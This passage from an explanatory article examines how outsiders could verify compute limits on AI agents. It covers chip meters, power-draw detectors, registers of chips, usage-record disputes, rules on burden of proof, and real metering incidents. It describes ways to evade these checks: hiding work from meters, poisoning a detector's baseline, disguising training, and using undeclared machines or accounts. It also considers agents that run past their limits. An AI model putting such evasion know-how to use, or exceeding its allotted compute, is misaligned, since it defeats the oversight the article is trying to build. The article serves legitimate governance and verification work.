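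Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. It is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier repeat the declared work with the chip in a known state, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

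Even 0.059 of a chip's peak capacity is a lot of computing for an agent. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 2.2 × 10^18 in two hours, and 5.9% of that is 1.3 × 10^17. The two-hour agent run in the first section needed 5.8 × 10^16, less than half as much. A real chip would manage fewer agents than this suggests because generating text uses the chip inefficiently, but the meter alone couldn't rule out an extra run.

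Electrical measurements are much better at identifying the type of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. It was less reliable against some attempts to disguise training, but a second test recovered most of the loss.

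In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that needs no examples of prohibited work. He recorded the supply current of an Nvidia H200 while it was idle or running declared inference, and fitted the detector to flag anything that looked different. Over a day of testing, it found all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

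The detector's reliability depends on the first recording, which sets its alarm threshold. When Kimpson mixed training into about a twentieth of that recording, the detector missed all the hidden training in one test and raised no alarm on declared work. Testing the alarm with known training would not have exposed the problem, because the detector still flagged ordinary training. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, and its operator did not adapt to the detector.

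Disguising the work can also require much more computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the strongest attack its researchers found escaped detection over the course of a day in about one run in seven, but needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

All of these experiments tested for hidden training. An agent that runs past its limit is doing inference, often with the same model and on the same chips as the declared work, so the current those chips draw would probably look normal. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a more active way to estimate how busy a chip is, using timing and memory measurements, even when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host. This might reveal extra inference, but Kimpson and colleagues caution that active tests run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

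Network traffic could help outsiders check agents in particular, since many of them use the web or serve outside customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to store hashes of the traffic. If an operator later leaves a request out of its records, the device still has its hash. The device doesn't directly prevent hidden work, and it misses an agent whose model and tools are all in the same building. Further devices on the internal network could narrow that gap.

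| Method | Stage of development | Can it tell an agent's work from other inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating declared work | Demonstrated in software | Only if the records identify the run |
| Weight snapshots | Proposed | No |
| Chip licences | Proposed, though chips already have counters | No |
| Sealed chip with a second processor | Proposed | Possibly, if its rules can identify a run |
| Current and power sensors | Tested in experiments | Not so far |
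| Network fingerprints | Proposed for data centres | Only if the verifier can link requests to a run |

### Machines that nobody declared

Even a perfect meter or clock covers only the machines that the verifier knows about. An operator could get around the meter by opening a second account with an ordinary cloud company, without having to hide a data centre. Even if that company measured the computing accurately, nobody would add its reading to the total.

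A register of chips would make it harder to own computing power in secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a register that uses an identifier to track every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, and compares it to the accounting for nuclear material. A register can show who owns a chip but not who is renting it at a given time, so it would need to be combined with cloud companies' customer records. It would also have to cover chips already sold. Shavit's version deliberately leaves out consumer devices.

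Inspectors can look for data centres missing from the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking buildings for hidden rooms, examining the records of data-centre equipment suppliers, and using satellite images to choose sites to inspect. It also warns that companies are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which are harder to find. Agents are even easier to spread out, because separate agents can work with little or no communication between them.

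Very large data centers would be difficult to build in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Few companies can make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and their construction could pass for mining. No single method would reliably find either kind of site, so the researchers recommend combining several.

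Power use can also point to a hidden site, but only a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller size, a data centre draws power much like a hotel, a supermarket or a cold-storage warehouse. The electricity company also has to cooperate, and its records don't include sites that generate their own power.

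A small site can run many agents. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 0.1 megawatts can power about 67 chips. An agent that generates 60 tokens a second with 100 billion active parameters needs 1.2 × 10^13 operations a second. If each chip runs at a tenth of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, it could support about eight such agents, and the whole site could support more than 500. The site would be useless for training a leading model, but its capacity isn't far below the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

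## Who decides when the records disagree?

Two records of the same run can differ even if the verifier knows about every machine and nobody has tampered with a meter, because meters start and stop at different moments and follow different rules about what to count.

A rented machine, for instance, has several possible start times. In *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues measured their usage of three cloud services and compared it with the bills. Amazon took 30 seconds on average, and as long as 264 seconds, to mark a machine as running after its launch. Thirty seconds is 0.4% of a two-hour run but 25% of a two-minute run, so the choice of starting event matters most when a limit covers thousands of short runs.

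Rounding can have a larger effect. Amazon charged by the full hour at the time. The researchers ended 272 runs within about ten seconds of the hour, and Amazon charged one hour for some and two for others. If an operator makes 60 runs of 61 minutes on one chip, an exact meter shows 61 accelerator-hours, while a meter that rounds each run up to the next full hour shows 120.

Honest records can also differ because they count retries, pauses or cached tokens differently. For example, a harness may count a failed request and its retry as one request, while the provider counts both. Jellinek and colleagues found a similar effect with disk operations, where their test machine recorded up to 4.6 times as many as Amazon billed. When they read and wrote at random places on the disk, which left Amazon little to combine or cache, the two counts differed by less than 1%. Amazon's meter was apparently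 working, but it counted operations after the cache had removed some of them.

Some entries arrive late or not at all. An hour's use appeared on Amazon's web page an average of more than six hours after the machine was launched. Google's bills took 2.2 days on average and 9.1 days at most. Two short runs never appeared in one kind of Amazon report, although every other kind included them. These measurements are more than a decade old, but delays still happen. Anthropic's *Outage in usage reporting* (2026) describes about 28 hours in February when the company's usage reports had errors and missing data, which it later restored. An auditor who compares records too early may see a shortfall that disappears a week later, so the parties need to agree on a date when the accounts become final.

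### Dishonest causes

Any of these explanations can also hide cheating. An operator can start its clock late, label work as waiting, delete entries and blame an outage, or move some of the agent's calls to another account. A provider that charges for use has an incentive to overstate it, and may round up or count failed requests. Someone with a stolen access key can also create use that appears in the provider's records but not in the operator's.

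Differences that always favour the same side can be a sign of cheating. Molina-Jimenez, Cook and Shrivastava (2009), in *On the Feasibility of Bilaterally Agreed Accounting of Resource Consumption*, suggest that customers use past records to detect persistent overestimates. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance that ten in a row all favour the operator is 1 in 1,024. But a difference in definitions also favours the same side every time. In every billed test of network traffic by Jellinek and colleagues, Amazon charged for slightly less than they had measured. A one-sided pattern is therefore a good reason to ask for the raw logs, but it doesn't prove cheating.

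### A limit of 100 accelerator-hours

Suppose an agent has a limit of 100 accelerator-hours. The operator's meter reads 97 and the cloud provider's reads 104, and each is accurate to within 5% of its reading. If a meter reads m and its error is at most e, the true amount lies between

m × (1 − e) and m × (1 + e)

The operator's meter therefore gives a range of 92.2 to 101.9, and the provider's gives 98.8 to 109.2. If both accuracy claims are correct and both meters count the same thing, the true amount lies in both ranges, between 98.8 and 101.9. The limit falls inside that overlap, so the records are not enough to tell whether it was exceeded.

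Averaging the records would be a mistake. The average here is 100.5, slightly over the limit, but the operator could bring it down to 99.5 by reporting 95 instead of 97.

A more accurate meter could settle the disagreement. If the provider's meter were accurate to 3%, its range would start at 100.9 and show a breach. If the operator's meter were accurate to 3% instead, its range would end at 99.9 and show compliance. If both meters were claimed to be accurate to 3%, their ranges would not overlap, so at least one would be less accurate than claimed or the two would be counting different things.

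When no better meter is available, the outcome depends on the rule for handling uncertainty. The rule could require the operator to show that it complied, or require the accuser to show a breach. Alternatively, the people who set the limit could build in a margin for error, name one meter in advance and accept its reading as is. The table shows how each rule works with a meter accurate to within 5%.

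| Rule | Highest reading that passes | Highest true use that can pass | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator bears the doubt | 95.2 | 100 | Operator fails |
| Accuser bears the doubt | 105.3 | 110.5 | Operator passes |
| Limit includes a margin | 100 | 105 | Fails on the provider's meter, passes on the operator's |

If the accuser has the burden of proof, the operator benefits from an inaccurate meter. Under a limit of 100, an operator whose meter is accurate only to within 20% could pass with a reading of up to 125. If the operator has the burden instead, it would have to stop at a reading of 83.3 with the same meter, so it has a reason to buy a better one. The operator can also avoid most disputes by stopping a little early, which the accuser can't do for it. It therefore makes sense to put the burden on the operator when a limit is meant to contain an agent.

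This rule can be unfair when somebody else runs the meter. A careless provider could make an honest operator fail, and no operator can prove that it had no other machines. Imposing a large fine should require stronger evidence than inspecting the logs or reducing the next allowance. In the example, the overlap might justify an inspection but not a fine.

The people who set a limit can avoid arguments about measurement error by building in a margin. If serious harm would begin only above 105 accelerator-hours, they can set the limit at 100 and treat any higher reading as a breach. But they have to name the meter whose reading will count before the run, or each side will choose the reading it prefers.

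The rules also need to cover missing records. Suppose an operator loses two hours of logs for a machine with eight chips. If the verifier counts the gap as zero, an operator can hide up to 16 accelerator-hours by deleting logs. If the verifier counts the full 16 unless other evidence shows less, the operator gains nothing by deleting them. An operator that loses logs through an honest fault may then have compute it never used counted against its limit, so it has a reason to keep a second copy with someone else.

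### Measurement by both sides

Disputes are easier to settle if the parties agree on records as the work proceeds, before they know the final total. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues propose that the customer and the provider each run their own meter. In their scheme, metering collects raw data, accounting turns the data into an amount of use, and billing turns that amount into a charge. Both sides know the rules for accounting and billing, so once they agree on the raw data, either can calculate the rest.

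They also choose an acceptable difference d in advance and report no conflict if

|provider's figure − customer's figure| ≤ d

If the difference is larger, their software tries to negotiate a single figure, for example by proposing a revised record. People resolve any differences that remain.

The provider and the customer exchange three signed messages for each record. The provider sends the record. The customer compares it with its own data and sends back a receipt and a decision to accept or reject it. The provider then confirms that it received the decision. Neither side can later deny having seen the record or claim to have given a different answer. A rejected record doesn't join the agreed set, but the signed messages remain as evidence, and the customer can include the size of the disagreement.

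Choosing d is harder for a limit than for a bill. In the example, the figures differ by 7 accelerator-hours. The software reports a conflict if d is 5 but not if d is 10, even though one figure is below the limit and the other is above it. The parties therefore also need a rule for which figure counts near the limit.

Frequent records would also help. If the parties compare figures after roughly every ten accelerator-hours, the first pair might be 9.7 and 10.4. With d set to 0.5 for each record, they would notice the disagreement with about 90 hours still to run and could look for the cause while the logs are recent.

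The scheme assumes that each side can collect its own data and wants to catch the other's errors. But under a cap, the operator and the provider may both prefer a low figure, as the previous section explained, so the verifier should control one of the meters. The scheme allows one party to place a tamper-resistant meter on the other's premises, and a verifier could do the same in a data centre.

### Rules a customer can recompute

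Molina-Jimenez and colleagues examined whether their scheme could work for Amazon's S3 storage service. A customer could count its own requests and the data it transferred, and should get the same totals as Amazon. Storage over time was harder to check. Amazon measured the stored amount at least twice a day and multiplied it by the time since the last measurement. With measurements 12 hours apart, a file uploaded an hour before one of them could be counted as stored for 12 hours, while a file uploaded and deleted between two measurements would not be counted at all. Amazon's published rules also didn't give customers enough information about when charging began or how their requests translated into stored data.

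The proposed remedy is for the provider to publish an accounting model, a set of rules that lets customers calculate their use to an agreed accuracy from data they can collect themselves. For an agent's accelerator-hours, the provider would have to state when it starts counting a chip's time, whether failed requests count, and how it divides a shared chip among customers.

Jellinek and colleagues propose that providers also publish the start and stop times they recorded and the time up to which their data is complete. The parties could then quickly identify differences caused by timing or late entries.

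A published calculation model helps only if the provider follows it and the customer can see all its inputs. For example, a customer who can't see an AI model's reasoning tokens can't recompute a total that includes them. Even with perfect rules, the customer may have to trust some of the provider's raw data.

### A notary

The two sides can also bring in a third party. *THEMIS* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2013) describes a cloud billing system in which a notary supervises each transaction between a customer and a provider. The notary produces evidence that binds both parties to the record and that either can verify if they later disagree. A TPM-protected monitor also checks whether the provider delivers the agreed quality of service.

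The notary's method is fast enough to use often. Each billing transaction took 4.89 milliseconds on average, compared with 82.51 milliseconds for a version based on ordinary public-key signatures.

A notary can prevent either side from quietly changing a record later. This would help if an operator tried to rewrite its logs after an investigation began. But both sides have to trust the notary, and notarizing a record doesn't make it accurate. If the provider's meter reads 104 when the true figure is 99, the notary preserves the 104. The parties would still need a second meter or a rule for deciding doubtful cases.

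### Why customers depend on the provider

All three procedures need the provider's cooperation, and providers have little reason to give it when customers already accept their bills. Most of the events behind a bill happen inside the provider's systems, where customers can't observe them. Jellinek and colleagues point out that combining many events into one line of a bill also suits providers, who then don't have to keep or publish the details. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues think a provider is very unlikely to accept a customer's figures alone. They also report that Amazon told customers not to rely on its usage statistics and logs to check their storage accounts.

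### METR's stolen key

Disagreements between records also go unnoticed if nobody compares them. METR (2026) reports that in March an attacker stole a key to its account with an AI developer and used it for three weeks. This usage was worth about $600,000, but METR paid nothing because the developer had given it free credits. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

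METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice:

- Its staff were used to large volumes of tokens and to frequent error messages, including many false reports that they had reached a rate limit.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show data on rate-limited requests to all users, so some of the staff couldn't see a possible warning sign.
- There was no bill to limit spending, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

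METR discovered the theft when it realised that none of its evaluations explained the increase in use. In effect, it compared its account's use with its own list of work, a comparison that two-sided accounting would make routine. The theft averaged almost $29,000 a day ($600,000 over three weeks), so a daily check might have caught it much sooner. At that rate, a $50,000 spending cap would have stopped the thief in less than two days even if nobody had checked. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and begun to monitor for unusual use.

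The case also shows a risk of resolving every doubt against the operator. The stolen use was on METR's account, so a verifier who attributed everything on the account to METR would have blamed the wrong party. But if claiming theft were enough to escape a limit, operators could claim it falsely. The verifier could require evidence of the theft, such as the time and network address of each request, and expect the operator to report it promptly.

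### The Grok Bot meter

Customers of Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceX, had a harder time establishing what had happened to the weekly allowances included in their subscriptions. SpaceX launched the agent in August 2026, and it had 800,000 paid weekly users by October, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Grok Bot is growing fast*. Some customers use it through Cursor, a programming tool.

On 1 November, users complained that their allowances had run out overnight. IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* describes a subscriber who had about half the allowance left around midnight and none by morning, but said no tasks had been running. Another subscriber's meter kept moving between about 77% and 100%, although their own tracking put their use below the limit. The team stopped work because it couldn't tell how much remained. Nobody has independently audited these users' reports.

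Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told a user who had asked for a reset that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He didn't say whether the company had reduced anyone's allowance. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high'* treats the change as a deliberate restriction.

IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* reports that Grok's official account on X attributed the jump to smaller allowances and to a separate display fault that had not affected the underlying count. It isn't clear whether a person wrote those replies. Under30CEO, relying on another outlet's report, says a Cursor employee called the jump a fault and said some counters stayed too high afterwards. SpaceX did not answer Fortune's request for comment, so the cause remains uncertain.

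Part of the difficulty is that the meter showed a percentage:

percentage used = amount used / allowance

If a company halves the allowance, a user's meter goes from 50% to 100% with no further use. One user reported a jump from 44% to 87% in 24 minutes, which is close to what halving would produce, but doubling the recorded use would produce the same jump. A meter that swings between 77% and 100% looks more like a fault. If the meter had shown the amount used and the allowance separately, users could have told whether the allowance had shrunk or the recorded use had grown.

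Background work and shared allowances are other possible causes. Grok Bot can keep working after a user closes their laptop, and under some subscriptions it shares its allowance with other products. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* attributes one disputed drain to use that spilled over into a second pool of credits, and calls this "expected behavior, not a metering error". A user then asked whether it would be a bug if the weekly meter stood at only 38%, and was told that nobody on the forum could judge without the account's exact numbers.

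An earlier fault at Cursor had the opposite effect. In *High Load, and usage percentage shows 0% and does not update*, a forum thread from around July 2026, users reported that the display was stuck at 0%. One of them found that the company's server was returning the correct figure, 3,000 units used out of 3,000. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, called it a display bug and said no usage data had been lost. But another user's software scheduled tasks according to the displayed percentage, and it kept starting them because the whole allowance appeared to be unused. Software that enforces a limit should therefore read the same count that the provider will use to settle a dispute, and stop if that count is unavailable.
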